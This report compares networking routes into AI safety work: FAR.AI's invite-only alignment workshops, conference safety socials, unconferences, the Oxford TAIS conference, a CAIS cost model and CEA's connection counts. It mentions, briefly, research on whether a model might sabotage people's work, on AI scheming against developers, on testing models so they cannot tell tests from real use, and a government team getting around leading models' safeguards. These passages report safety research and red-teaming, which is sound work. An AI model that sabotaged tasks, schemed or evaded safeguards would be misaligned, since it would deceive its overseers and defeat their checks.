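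Making interviews easier to attend can also do harm. *Interview Hoarding* (Manjunath and Morrill, 2021) studies the market for junior doctors in the United States, where hospitals also moved interviews online. Suppose two hospitals can each interview one doctor, and both prefer Alice to Bob. If Alice has time for only one interview, she goes to her favourite hospital, the other interviews Bob, and both doctors get jobs. If she can do both interviews by video, she still takes only one job, Bob gets no interview, and the other hospital hires nobody. The paper proves more generally that if doctors can accept more interviews but hospitals offer no more, no doctor who would have had a job before is better off, and many may be worse off.

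The economists' experience suggests that an employer who already has someone's application can do a first interview remotely. It is weaker evidence about later stages, because the AEA takes no position on whether flyouts should be in person. The AEA also relied on what people told it about convenience rather than on a comparison of how well people hired each way did their jobs.

Economists still meet in person for less formal contact. The January 2027 meeting will include an AEA networking lunch that seats students and junior scholars with senior economists. The National Tax Association publishes a list of job candidates who will attend its conference in Miami and invites employers to arrange meetings with them. At its annual meeting in July 2026, the American agricultural economists' association (AAEA) offered employers private rooms for interviews as well as tables for informal talks.

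A video call could replace the physicist's first interview with the London team, but not the chance remark in Berlin through which she learned that the team existed. An economist needs such luck less, because the AEA's job list includes most of the jobs she might want.

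## Invite-only alignment workshops

The physicist from Warsaw was lucky to hear about the London team at EAGxBerlin, because the conference covers every cause in effective altruism and few people there could have told her about it. At an alignment workshop, nearly everyone works on AI safety or is thinking of starting, so several people at her lunch table might know about the team. But she would need an invitation from FAR.AI, which runs the main series.

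### From San Francisco to Seoul

The first workshop brought 80 machine learning researchers to San Francisco in February 2023. FAR.AI counts it as the start of its series, but researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised it. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* records that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened the event with a talk on the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. FAR.AI hosted the second workshop, in New Orleans, and has run the series since. FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, Adam Gleave, has often helped plan the programme.

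The table combines the dates in FAR.AI's *Past Events* with the attendance it reported after each workshop.

| Place | Date | Guests | Conference nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | None |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Santa Cruz | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR |
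| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML |

That makes about 1,370 attendances in three and a half years, fewer than EA Global London drew in one weekend in 2025. The number of different people is smaller because some guests came several times.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop. That is about $1,100 per guest, though FAR.AI may have had other income, and the money may also have paid for an evening party with many more people. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) later announced $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and outreach as a whole. A year after that, FAR.AI received $6.65 million over two years for the same work, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025). We can't work out the cost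 of a workshop from either of these larger grants, because the programme they fund also runs other events.

FAR.AI has since found more donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. FAR.AI argued that having several funders helps it stay independent. The $30 million-plus total also covers its research, so outsiders can't tell how much industry money, if any, goes to the workshops. FAR.AI planned to hold three workshops a year instead of two and to reach new regions. By early October 2026, it had held two that year.

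### Why they take place beside larger conferences

Five of the eight workshops took place just before or alongside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three best-known academic conferences on machine learning. A professor with a paper at ICML in Vienna is already making the trip, probably at her university's expense, and needs only an extra hotel night to attend the workshop. If FAR.AI held it in another month, she would have to make a separate trip for a subject she may not work on yet.

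This matters because FAR.AI wants to reach such people. *What's New at FAR.AI* describes machine learning researchers as the main audience for the organization's workshops and says guests came to New Orleans to learn about AI safety and find collaborators. FAR.AI has used the same approach in other fields. In May 2026, alongside a computer security conference in San Francisco, it and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on verifying how companies develop AI. Experts in cryptography or secure hardware are more likely to attend that conference than NeurIPS.

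The location also makes it easy to add a larger social. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports that more than 500 guests came to the evening event in New Orleans, over three times as many as attended the workshop. In Vienna, about 250 researchers came to an open social after a workshop for 129. People FAR.AI hasn't invited to a workshop may therefore still meet some of its attendees.

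But a large conference mainly brings to town people who have an accepted paper or an employer willing to pay. The physicist has no machine learning papers, so she would have to pay for the whole journey to Singapore or San Diego for a one- or two-day workshop, and London would be much cheaper for her.

### How FAR.AI chooses its guests

Anyone can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*. It asks about the person's experience, research interests and goals, whether they already do AI safety research, what holds that research back, and what they are searching for. It doesn't ask about effective altruism. A link to a Google Scholar profile, which lists papers and citations, is optional but "highly preferred". This favors an established professor who has never thought about AI safety over a good engineer who has never published.

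FAR.AI tells applicants on the form not to expect a reply by default, whereas CEA gives most EA Global applicants a decision within ten working days. If the physicist hears nothing, she can't tell whether FAR.AI has turned her down or might invite her to a later event. The form could help her even if she never gets an invitation, because she can let FAR.AI share her profile with partner organisations that may have something to offer her.

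Most of the workshops had a programme committee. *London Alignment Workshop* lists the London committee's members as Gleave, a Google DeepMind scientist, a professor from Illinois and the head of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit. FAR.AI doesn't say whether these committees choose the guests or only the speakers. It also doesn't publish the number of applicants, so the workshops' approval rate can't be compared with EA Global's 84%.

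Invite-only workshops can be open to people the organisers don't already know. The *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, which FAR.AI and a Boston-area partner scheduled for 28 September 2026, was described as invite-only but accepted applications and reviewed them as they came in. It was for academics, from PhD students to professors, at Harvard, MIT and other leading universities.

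### Talks, panels and time to talk

The programmes are dense. In Singapore, FAR.AI fitted more than 40 presentations into one day, 20 of them five minutes long, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Subjects that recur across workshops include testing models for dangerous abilities, making them harder to misuse, regulation, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

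For people looking for work or money, the sessions about the field itself may be more useful. The San Diego workshop had a panel of leading alignment funders and ended with one of safety researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An academic thinking of changing subject could hear in one day what funders were looking for and which problems worried the companies. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Jesse Hoogland launched a new alignment organisation called Resolution in Seoul. Few other audiences would include as many people who might want to work for or with it.

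Some workshops leave more room for discussion. Evening sessions at the Bay Area workshop in Santa Cruz covered whether current safety work was enough and what had happened to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the month before (Tan, 2024, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*). The day after the Vienna workshop, nearly 100 people stayed for an informal "unconference" with 18 more short talks and five sessions on various topics (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*).

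### The off-the-record rule

In London, everything people said at the venue or wrote on the event's platforms was off the record by default. A participant could waive this for a conversation by clearly agreeing to let someone report it. Plenary speakers could choose to speak on the record, and the organisers told the audience which sessions were public. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* sets out the same rules for Seoul.

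FAR.AI let journalists who registered as press walk around the London venue and talk to anyone, as long as they wore their badges and kept to the rule. Only they and the organisers could conduct interviews for publication or write about the workshop for news outlets. Anyone who broke the rules could be removed or barred from later events.

The rule makes some useful conversations easier. A researcher at an AI company may have tried a safety method and found that it didn't work. She could tell an academic who is about to spend a year on the same method, without worrying that a newspaper will report that her company's safety research has failed. Her employer's confidentiality agreement still limits what she can tell him.

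People outside can't check what influential researchers tell each other in private. If a researcher said in public that a method worked but told colleagues over coffee that it hadn't, a reporter who overheard her couldn't publish the contradiction without her consent, and newcomers who weren't there would keep working on the method. FAR.AI partly addresses this by putting talks on YouTube, including the London ones, but the recordings leave out the private conversations.

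The published rule mainly covers reporting and doesn't make clear whether a guest may privately pass on what she has learned, which matters for jobs. Suppose the head of the London team mentions at lunch that he will be hiring once a grant comes through. The policy researcher should probably ask him before telling the physicist.

### Kyung Eun Lim's two days in London

Kyung Eun Lim's *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes in unusual detail what a newcomer did at the London workshop. Like the physicist from Warsaw, Lim had a background in physics. She had then worked on machine learning in industry before entering AI safety through a fellowship in Cambridge.

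She wrote that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied, and she knew of about four who were invited. If there were only four, about 27 had applied, and one more invitation would have raised the share to nearly 19%. The figure is informal and comes from a single fellowship that had already selected its members strictly, so it is weak evidence of the odds for a professor or an engineer at an AI company.

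Lim began receiving meeting invitations on the Swapcard app before the workshop, and she booked three or four meetings a day, or six to eight in all. That is no more than people usually have at EA Global, but it let her meet 3% or 4% of the guests. The same number of meetings would cover about half a percent of a 1,500-person conference. She also had many unplanned conversations over meals and coffee, and sometimes joined other people's one-on-ones when the topics overlapped.

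Lim was working on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. She wanted a way to tell whether the knowledge was gone or the model had only stopped showing it. She asked many researchers why most of them studied activations, the numbers a model computes for a particular input, instead of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some defended studying activations. Others asked her exactly what she was trying to find out, which she found more useful than a direct answer.

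Two people separately told her to talk to the same researcher, who had thought about her problem longer than she had and criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. During a coffee break, another researcher showed her a paper in progress and suggested they might collaborate after the fellowship.

Lim thought that strict selection had made people friendlier to her, because they assumed that anyone in the room was worth talking to. Some EA Global attendees see the same benefit in its admissions bar. But she had been to only one such workshop, and she wrote about it that same month, too soon to know whether the collaboration would happen. The fellows who didn't get in might have described the selection differently.

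### A summit for people who already run things

CEA's Summit on Existential Security is also invite-only, but it focuses less on research than on helping established and emerging decision-makers and funders get to know each other. It suits experts on pandemics as much as experts on AI.

Attendance at the summit grew by 27% between 2023 and 2024, to 213. Over the same period, attendees' average rating of how likely they were to recommend it rose from 8.37 to 8.97 out of 10. EA Global scored about 8.8 in 2024, so guests at the smaller, more selective summit were only slightly more enthusiastic. CEA planned to hold the summit again in 2025, but no attendance figures for 2025 or 2026 seem to be available.

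The physicist would have little chance of an invitation so early in her career. She could still benefit from the summit if the head of the London team met a funder there and secured the grant that would pay for her job. A funder and a manager can arrange a grant more easily when newcomers aren't queuing to talk to them.

### What different guests can gain

An academic from outside the field has the most to learn from an alignment workshop. In a day or two, she can find out which problems safety researchers consider open, which of them suit her skills and who might fund the work. She also brings expertise they need, such as in game theory or security. In London, for example, Vincent Conitzer used game theory to propose safety tests that a model couldn't distinguish from real use, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

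Meeting people at FAR.AI's events could also help her get a grant. FAR.AI's grant programme had $12 million from Open Philanthropy, but *Grantmaking* explains that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because FAR.AI had little capacity to assess applications. A mathematician who knows nobody in AI safety has no obvious way to get nominated, but a good talk at a workshop might persuade someone to nominate her.

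Researchers at AI companies already know the field and probably don't need grants, but workshops offer them criticism from people at rival companies and from government testers, which they can't easily get at work. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that Sam Bowman of Anthropic went through his company's 60-page assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and that researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute described how they had got around the safeguards of every leading model they tested. Company researchers can also look for people to hire, some of whom they have already heard explain their research.

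Newcomers like Lim get quick feedback and introductions at these workshops, but they are the group least likely to be invited. An employer might learn more about the physicist from an hour spent arguing about her project at a workshop than from a half-hour career chat at EAGxBerlin. She needs a project to discuss, so she may have to do a fellowship or a first piece of independent research before the workshop.

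### Few published results

FAR.AI has published attendance figures, talk summaries, recordings and praise from guests, but its reports on the eight workshops don't include counts of the jobs, papers or changes of research topic that followed. Tan called the New Orleans workshop a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream, but gave no evidence that separates its effect from that of other events in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared.

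The testimonials in *Past Events* aren't a fair sample either. They may well be sincere, but all three come from people who sat on a programme committee or gave a keynote. Brad Knox of the University of Texas, who called the workshop "the most productive academic event per unit of time that I've been to", sat on the programme committee for Vienna. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who calls the series her go-to event in alignment, served on the committee for Santa Cruz and gave the opening talk there. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave the keynote at three of the eight workshops.

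A different FAR.AI event had a clearer result. In April 2024, FAR.AI held a meeting in Berkeley for leading scientists who had separately arrived at similar ideas about giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They then wrote a position paper on what they called Guaranteed Safe AI. Since they already agreed on so much, they might have written something similar without meeting, but perhaps later or in several competing versions. FAR.AI also helped organise an international dialogue of scientists that ended in a public statement. A meeting's result is easier to see when the guests set out to produce a document than when they come to hear about each other's work.

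Resolution is harder to count as a result of the Seoul workshop, because Hoogland announced it there and so must have planned it earlier. If he later hired someone he met that day, the hire would be partly a result of the workshop, but it wouldn't appear in a list of new organisations.

FAR.AI's form already records whether applicants do AI safety research and what they are looking for. To find out more, FAR.AI could ask both its guests and the applicants it didn't invite the same questions a year later. The guests would probably do better even without the workshop, because FAR.AI chose them for their promise, but even a rough comparison would be more informative than attendance figures.

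### What small rooms gain and miss

The case for keeping these workshops small and selective resembles CEA's defence of its admissions bar, but a shared subject also saves time. If everyone knows the basic arguments, two researchers can start with the problem they disagree about. At an event with several thousand people, an organiser would need to do much more to arrange the kind of introduction that Lim got twice by chance.

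One objection is that the same people have too much influence over the discussion. Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safety and policy, spoke at all six workshops from Vienna to Seoul. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, spoke or led a session at five of the eight. Both may have been good choices each time. But organisers tend to invite people they have heard before, who then become better known and more likely to nominate or recommend each other. A critic who thinks the field has chosen the wrong problems may never apply, or may lack the papers that would impress the organisers.

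The programmes do include disagreement. In London, Christopher Summerfield compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes language. He argued that circular methods might be misleading researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the Vienna workshop that researchers could reverse-engineer AI models into algorithms people can understand. Seventeen months later, in San Diego, he explained why his team had dropped its more ambitious reverse-engineering plans for more practical work. However, both men have worked at institutions close to the centre of the field, so their talks are better evidence of disagreement among insiders than of openness to outsiders.

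FAR.AI has broadened participation in other ways. The Seoul committee came from universities in South Korea and China, and the speakers included researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua and Fudan. This brought in people who seldom appear at meetings in California, though most were already established in AI or government.

Access is harder to fix, because every extra guest makes the workshop a little less selective. Organizers could reserve 20 of 200 places for qualified applicants whom nobody on the committee knows, and fill them by lottery. The other 180 guests would still meet mostly people they had come to see. The physicist would have a small chance of a place, which is better than filling in a form that the organizers may never answer.

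## Safety socials and open events around machine learning conferences

The physicist from Warsaw could attend a safety social at NeurIPS without an invitation from FAR.AI and without explaining her career plans. But she would normally need a conference badge, which thousands of people with no interest in AI safety also have.

### Who approves each event and who may enter

A small committee led by the social chairs selects the official socials at NeurIPS. For the 2026 conference, any registered attendee could propose one by emailing the chairs a single page. NeurIPS requires at least two organisers from different institutions and looks for topics that would appeal to at least 150 to 200 people. It provides a room from seven to nine in the evening and discourages proposals with a commercial purpose. Organisers and guests must all register for the conference, and organisers don't get free registration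 for running a social.

At ICML 2026, people needed a tutorial registration to attend Monday's socials and a main conference registration to attend those on Wednesday and Thursday. They didn't have to sign up for the socials separately.

An official workshop is a small scientific meeting within the conference, where researchers discuss work in progress. Organisers compete for these slots, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%. Guests can register for the workshop days alone, but they can't attend without registering. WiML, a group for women in machine learning, told people coming to its 2025 workshop that they needed a NeurIPS registration for either the conference or the workshops.

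At an unconference, participants propose and run the sessions themselves. If the organisers hire a room outside the convention centre, they don't need the conference's approval and can admit people without badges. The same is true of an unofficial party or dinner, where the host pays and decides who comes. A dinner has few seats, so the host usually picks the guests. Parties vary more in whom they admit. The AI company Poolside advertised its evening at NeurIPS 2025 as a "closed gathering", while other hosts take anyone who signs up online until the room is full.

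| Event | Who approves it | Who may enter | What a guest pays, besides travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official social | The conference's social chairs | Anyone registered for that part of the conference | The conference fee |
| Official workshop | The conference's workshop chairs | Anyone registered for the conference or the workshops, depending on the rules | The fee for those days |
| Unconference off site | Its own organisers | People who apply or sign up | Often nothing |
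| Unofficial party or dinner | The host | Whomever the host admits | Usually nothing |

### Safety events in 2025 and 2026

Tamirisa and Bharathi invited researchers who worked on safety or were interested in it to a lunchtime meeting at ICLR in Singapore in April 2025 (*ML Safety Social*). It began with a half-hour panel and some questions, followed by conversation over drinks and snacks. They expected at least 150 people. Their similar events at the three big machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew between 150 and 300.

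NeurIPS accepted eight socials for San Diego in December 2025, and two dealt with the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, and the British government's AI Security Institute organised one, a panel on the subject. The next evening, Tatia Tsmindashvili and Raphael Kalandadze ran the other, on how to test such agents (NeurIPS, 2025).

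The UK AI Security Institute also held parties of its own. At one, during ICML in Vancouver in July 2025, it offered food and drinks a 20-minute walk from the convention centre and told guests that it was hiring researchers and engineers. The sign-up page lists 347 people as having gone. A workshop on technical AI governance, which covers tools for checking and enforcing rules about AI, held a party the same week. It was open to people who hadn't been to the workshop, and its page, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025*, lists 225 guests. Both numbers may include people who registered but didn't turn up.

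The UK AI Security Institute had to open a waitlist for its party at NeurIPS 2025 because demand exceeded the space. It also presented ten papers and co-hosted a full-day workshop at the conference (UK AI Security Institute, *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025). A researcher could therefore have met its staff at a poster, at the official panel or at the party.

None of the 12 official socials at ICML 2026 in Seoul was about AI safety in general. One on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, included safety among its topics, and another covered decentralised training as a guard against concentrated power. FAR.AI held a workshop for a broader safety crowd that week, but it was by invitation only.

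### Researchers who would not apply to EA Global

Suppose a computer vision researcher has six published papers and has never heard of effective altruism. She wouldn't think to apply to EA Global, and her application would do badly if she did. But she is already at NeurIPS to present a paper, and the programme lists an end-of-day panel on agent safety with free drinks. An employer who talks to her there has found someone with the technical skills, though she may know little about AI safety. The Warsaw physicist has roughly the opposite profile, with a settled interest in testing models but no record in machine learning.

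A technical employer might hold a party in Vancouver during ICML, as well as sending staff to EA Global, because people with the skills it needs go to ICML anyway. The AI Security Institute told its guests that many of its nearly 90 technical staff had come from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Machine learning conferences are too big to bring safety researchers together without dedicated events. Boris the Brave (2025), in *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, put attendance at 29,000, so a safety social that drew 300 people would have reached about 1% of attendees. He had recently joined the AI safety organisation Timaeus, went partly to meet other safety researchers, and described the trip as incredible. jeybird248, an undergraduate who also works on AI safety, had a worse time there. In *Reflection*, the student recalls that people offered praise for starting early and then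 ended the conversation, and that "AI safety" often meant little more to them than "not reinforcement learning", the subject that dominated the conference. A safety social would have helped, because everyone there would have chosen to talk about safety.

There seem to be no published counts of how many guests at safety socials are new to the subject. Organisers invite both people who already work on safety and people who are curious about it, and friends who see each other twice a year may spend the evening together. A two-hour social that starts with a half-hour panel leaves only 90 minutes for meeting people, enough for nine ten-minute conversations, and guests can't read one another's profiles beforehand.

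### The Center for AI Safety's estimate

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), commissioned by CAIS, models the value of a safety social at NeurIPS, a safety workshop there with prizes for papers, and a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system.

The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is roughly a year's work by an average machine learning research scientist on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models hard to fool. For each person, the model calculates

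*s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

over the next 60 years. Here *s* is how many scientists a person in that role counts as, and *a* is ability. The other terms are the time spent on research (*h*), its relevance to safety (*r*), productivity (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance of still being in AI (*q*). The benefit of the social is the total with it minus the total without it.

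For the social, which cost about $5,200, the model builds up the answer in steps:

| Step | Research years gained |
|---|---|
| About 300 people come, and each one's research becomes more relevant by 0.01 | 180 |
| A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one | 400 |
| The gain in relevance rises to about 0.05 | 2,100 |
| Later work counts for less, productivity varies and some people leave AI | 150 |

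In the first step, 0.01 over 60 years gives each person 0.6 of a research year. The second step makes the 300 guests count as about 670 scientists, partly because PhD students gain weight after they graduate. The last step matters most to the total, since the model treats research done a year later as 20% less valuable. At that rate, 60 years are worth only about four and a half. The result is therefore close to

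670 × 0.05 × 4.5 ≈ 150

That comes to 29,000 research years per million dollars, compared with 3,300 for the workshop, 390 for the competition, and 170 for paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year.

The figure of 0.05 is the weakest part of the model. It means that two hours of panel and conversation make the average guest's research more relevant to safety, and that the change lasts a career. A reader who read the code calculated that the social raised relevance by about a quarter in the model, and was surprised that one evening could add half a research year per guest. The modellers had asked practitioners for their beliefs about participants' research and then adjusted the answers for consistency. They called this "not a robust method" and recommended comparing participants' research before and after taking part with that of a control group.

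A professor who switched permanently from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness would count for 10 × 4.5, or 45 research years. The estimate of 150 research years requires the equivalent of three or four such professors among the 300 guests, or about 33 ordinary scientists. That isn't absurd, but it is a lot for one evening. CAIS could check the guests' later papers for such shifts in research topic. The weights also imply that at least 40 of the guests were professors, and an organiser could check this against the badges.

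The social would still look cost-effective if its estimated benefit were much smaller. If the change in research faded completely after a year, the benefit would be about 30 research years. If the gain in relevance were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the benefit would be three research years, or nearly 600 per million dollars, which is still more than three times the figure for the funded scientist. The main reason is the low cost of about $15 a guest, which is possible because the guests' employers have already paid to bring them to the conference. The result does not mean that $1 million would buy 29,000 research years, because a second social at the same conference would probably attract many of the same people. The model's assumptions also make socials harder to expand than workshops.

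These comparisons also depend on how CAIS ranks research subjects. The modellers found that the results could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible sets of views on relevance. CAIS also has a stake in the results because it helps run safety socials, although it presented the numbers as an aid to decisions and didn't fully endorse them. The estimate dates from 2023, and under the model's discount, the same change in someone's research would be worth about half as much in 2026.

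### Unconferences beside NeurIPS

*AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (Lummis and Luduena, 2022) describes a free one-day event for up to 100 people near the convention centre in New Orleans. Participants had to apply using a form. They could lead a half-hour discussion or give a ten-minute talk, and they used Swapcard to book one-on-one meetings. CAIS was a partner, and a private donor funded the event. The organisers said they had confirmed participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and many universities.

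The format gives a newcomer more to do than a social does. The physicist could offer a discussion about testing for dangerous abilities, and anyone who joined it would hear how she thinks.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the unconferences held beside NeurIPS. The 2022 announcement includes only praise from two people who attended in 2018 or 2019. One of them, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, said the small discussion groups had introduced him to new perspectives. A forum reader was tentatively interested in the 2022 event but thought the plans were vague and late, and then found that the flight they needed had sold out.

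The later events moved online. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* describes a four-day version in May 2024, and Horizon Events' *Non-profit facilitating progress in AI safety R&D through events* sought funding for a three-day successor with a tool for matching participants. Meeting online spares people the flight but loses the main advantage of New Orleans, where a machine learning researcher with a free Monday could walk over.

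### Getting into the conference

NeurIPS 2026 guarantees one place for each accepted paper in its core tracks, reserved for the author who presents it (NeurIPS, 2026). Co-authors have to register with the general public, first come, first served. People who miss out can join a waitlist for one of the three sites, and NeurIPS partly randomises the order in which it offers them places. Someone without a paper who only wants to attend a two-hour social may therefore be unable to get in. Registration can reopen after selling out, as it did for Sydney and Atlanta once NeurIPS had dealt with authors and the waitlists (NeurIPS, 2026).

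An accepted workshop paper also comes with one reserved place, if the workshop's organisers submit the details in time. This is probably the physicist's best way in. Boris the Brave had a poster at an interpretability workshop, and a poster gives strangers a reason to start talking. The physicist would have to finish a piece of research first, and she would still pay the fee. NeurIPS gives a student discount only to full-time students, so somebody who has left university to retrain in AI safety doesn't get it.

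Holding NeurIPS at three sites makes travel easier for some people. The physicist can get to Paris cheaply and without a visa, whereas Sydney would mean a day of flying each way. But NeurIPS planned to hold most of its socials in Sydney and only a few in Paris and Atlanta, so there may be no safety social in Paris.

An applicant from Lagos needs a visa for any of the three. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* says that the host governments alone decide visa applications and that attendees are responsible for their own. Under NeurIPS's *Registration Cancellation Policy*, a person whose visa is refused before 12 November gets the full registration fee back, but this doesn't cover flights or hotels. An unofficial party may not require a conference badge, but guests still have to be in the city.

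People also have to know an event exists. An official social appears in the conference programme, so a vision researcher can come across it by accident. The institute's party in Vancouver had its own sign-up page, which showed the address only to people who registered. Newsletters such as AI Safety Events and Training list many gatherings, but their readers presumably follow the field already. An organiser who wants newcomers would do better to put a notice beside the coffee at a workshop on another subject.

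### A free conference in Oxford

The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) is more open, because it has no admissions bar and doesn't require a ticket to another event. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* announced a free day at Oxford's Examination Schools on 14 May 2026, open to people of any background or research experience. The building had room for 300 people, including staff and speakers, and the organisers gave out places in the order people registered. Anyone could watch online, though the organisers didn't plan to broadcast every talk.

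Open admission didn't deter well-known speakers. The programme listed Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who argued in his talk that they are "not the way to alignment". But invited speakers get an audience in return for coming. CEA worries that open admission would deter senior people who would come only to meet others, and the speaker list doesn't show whether it does.

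No attendance count or survey from Oxford seems to be available. The first TAIS, in Tokyo in April 2024, is better documented. It drew 105 people in person, and 26 of the 68 who answered a survey said they were new to AI safety. About 45% of respondents reported meeting a new research collaborator, which is almost 30% of attendees even if nobody who skipped the survey met one. Newcomers were as likely to report one as people already in the field. People with many highly cited papers were much less likely to report a new collaborator, perhaps because they already had enough. The survey was done too soon to show whether any of these new collaborators went on to do research together.

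The online audience for the Tokyo event was larger but much less engaged. About 400 people watched some of the stream, but never more than 18 at once. A free broadcast therefore does little to help someone in Lagos who needs a professional contact.

In Tokyo, 60% of those surveyed wanted more structured networking and only 30% wanted more lectures. Two years later, the Oxford programme still had eight talks and two panels in a single day, with an hour and 45 minutes of breaks and an informal party afterwards. The physicist would have had to find the right people over lunch without an app. The organisers could share attendees' names, affiliations and email addresses with sponsors unless attendees opted out. One sponsor was MATS, a fellowship programme that trains new AI safety researchers, so she might have heard from it afterwards even if she had spoken to nobody.

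## What connection counts measure

After the Tokyo conference, the organisers asked people whether they had met a new research collaborator. At its own conferences, CEA asks more broadly how many new connections each person made. CEA (2021) defined a connection as "someone you feel comfortable reaching out to to ask for a favor", and called this a relatively high bar. It later gave the example of an attendee who plans to publish a blog post and would feel comfortable contacting the new connection about it.

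CEA gets the total for a conference by multiplying two numbers:

connections = attendees × average number of new connections that survey respondents report

Suppose the physicist from Warsaw leaves EAGxBerlin willing to ask a favour of eight people she met there. She enters eight on the feedback form. If she doesn't fill it in, CEA in effect assigns her the average number of connections reported by the people who did.

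EAGxCambridge's organisers published the exact question from their 2023 survey. Attendees could give a reasonable estimate, counting both people they had met for the first time and people they had known for a while but hadn't felt comfortable contacting until then. A second question covered impactful connections, meaning "connections which might accelerate (or have accelerated) you on your path to impact", such as a new collaborator or someone who might connect the attendee to a job opportunity. The policy researcher who knew about the London team would count under both questions. CEA published its 2024 totals for EA Global without the question, so the wording there may have differed slightly.

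### Why CEA chose this measure

In 2021 CEA wrote that past surveys, such as one by Open Philanthropy, suggested that its events had their impact mainly through connections between individuals. A reader who had worked on the EA Survey, a separate questionnaire for the whole movement, couldn't remember a question about this in Open Philanthropy's survey. CEA replied that it had mostly meant the qualitative data. Qualitative answers can show that people valued someone they had met, but not how much of an event's value came from those meetings.

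The reader instead cited the EA Survey, in which about 1.6 people said they had made an important new connection at EA Global or EAGx for every person who said they had learned something important there. That is a modest lead for connections, and the ratio doesn't show how many connections or lessons each person had in mind or how valuable they were. A later analysis of event surveys put learning ahead of connections, but it defined learning broadly enough to include finding a session interesting.

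*Supporting online connections* cited Open Philanthropy's survey for the finding that 38% of people named personal contacts as the largest influence on their ability to have a positive impact. A reader pointed out that the 2020 EA Survey had the same wording and practically the same result, so someone may have confused the two surveys again. Whichever survey it came from, the figure includes contacts made outside conferences. It supports CEA's belief that contacts matter, but doesn't show that a conference that produces twice as many contacts does twice as much good.

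Connections are a practical measure because attendees can count them as soon as they get home, whereas an organiser who wanted to count jobs would have to wait many months.

### The totals from 2019 to 2026

CEA estimated 8,938 new connections for its EA Global conferences in 2019, 15,521 for 2020 and 17,108 for 2021. Only the 2020 figure includes EAGx, and all of the 2020 events took place online. CEA warned that it probably overestimates connections more at online events, where fewer people complete the survey and attendees vary more in how much they take part.

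About 10,700 of the 2021 connections came from one conference in London that October, CEA's first large in-person event since the pandemic began. About 900 people attended in person and reported an average of 10.24 new connections each, while 630 attended online and reported an average of 2.41. CEA called the conference its best event yet and thought it was probably more valuable than all its 2019 events combined. The connection totals are consistent with that if a connection made in 2021 was worth about as much as one made in 2019.

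Before the conference, CEA projected 11,285 connections by assuming 8.3 per in-person attendee and four per online attendee. Both averages were wrong in opposite directions, so the projected total was close to the actual one.

EAGx conferences have reported similar averages. EAGxBerkeley reported 8.1 connections per person for December 2022. EAGxNYC's long retrospective estimated 5,400 connections for 2023, or 10.8 per attendee, and called this the highest reached at an event in the United States. EAGxNYC's shorter public post gives 10.9 and claims the record only among American EAGx events.

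The New York organisers also reported 6,954 connections on Swapcard, or 13.4 per person, about a quarter more than the survey estimate. Some people evidently accepted contacts they wouldn't ask for a favour, so the survey question filters out some of the weakest ties.

In 2024, CEA reported about 27,000 connections and 11,500 impactful connections from three EA Global conferences with 2,870 attendances. That is 9.4 connections per attendance, of which 4.0 were impactful.

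The share of connections that were impactful, 43%, is close to the shares at other events. OllieBase, who ran CEA's programme for community events, introduced the question in a follow-up survey about events held in the second half of 2022. The table compares his averages with the later totals.

| Event | Connections | Impactful connections | Impactful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person EAGx conferences, late 2022 | 7.8 per attendee | 3.3 per attendee | 42% |
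| EAGxVirtual, 2022 | 3.7 per attendee | 1.5 per attendee | 41% |
| Small retreats funded by CEA, late 2022 | 6.8 per attendee | 2.9 per attendee | 43% |
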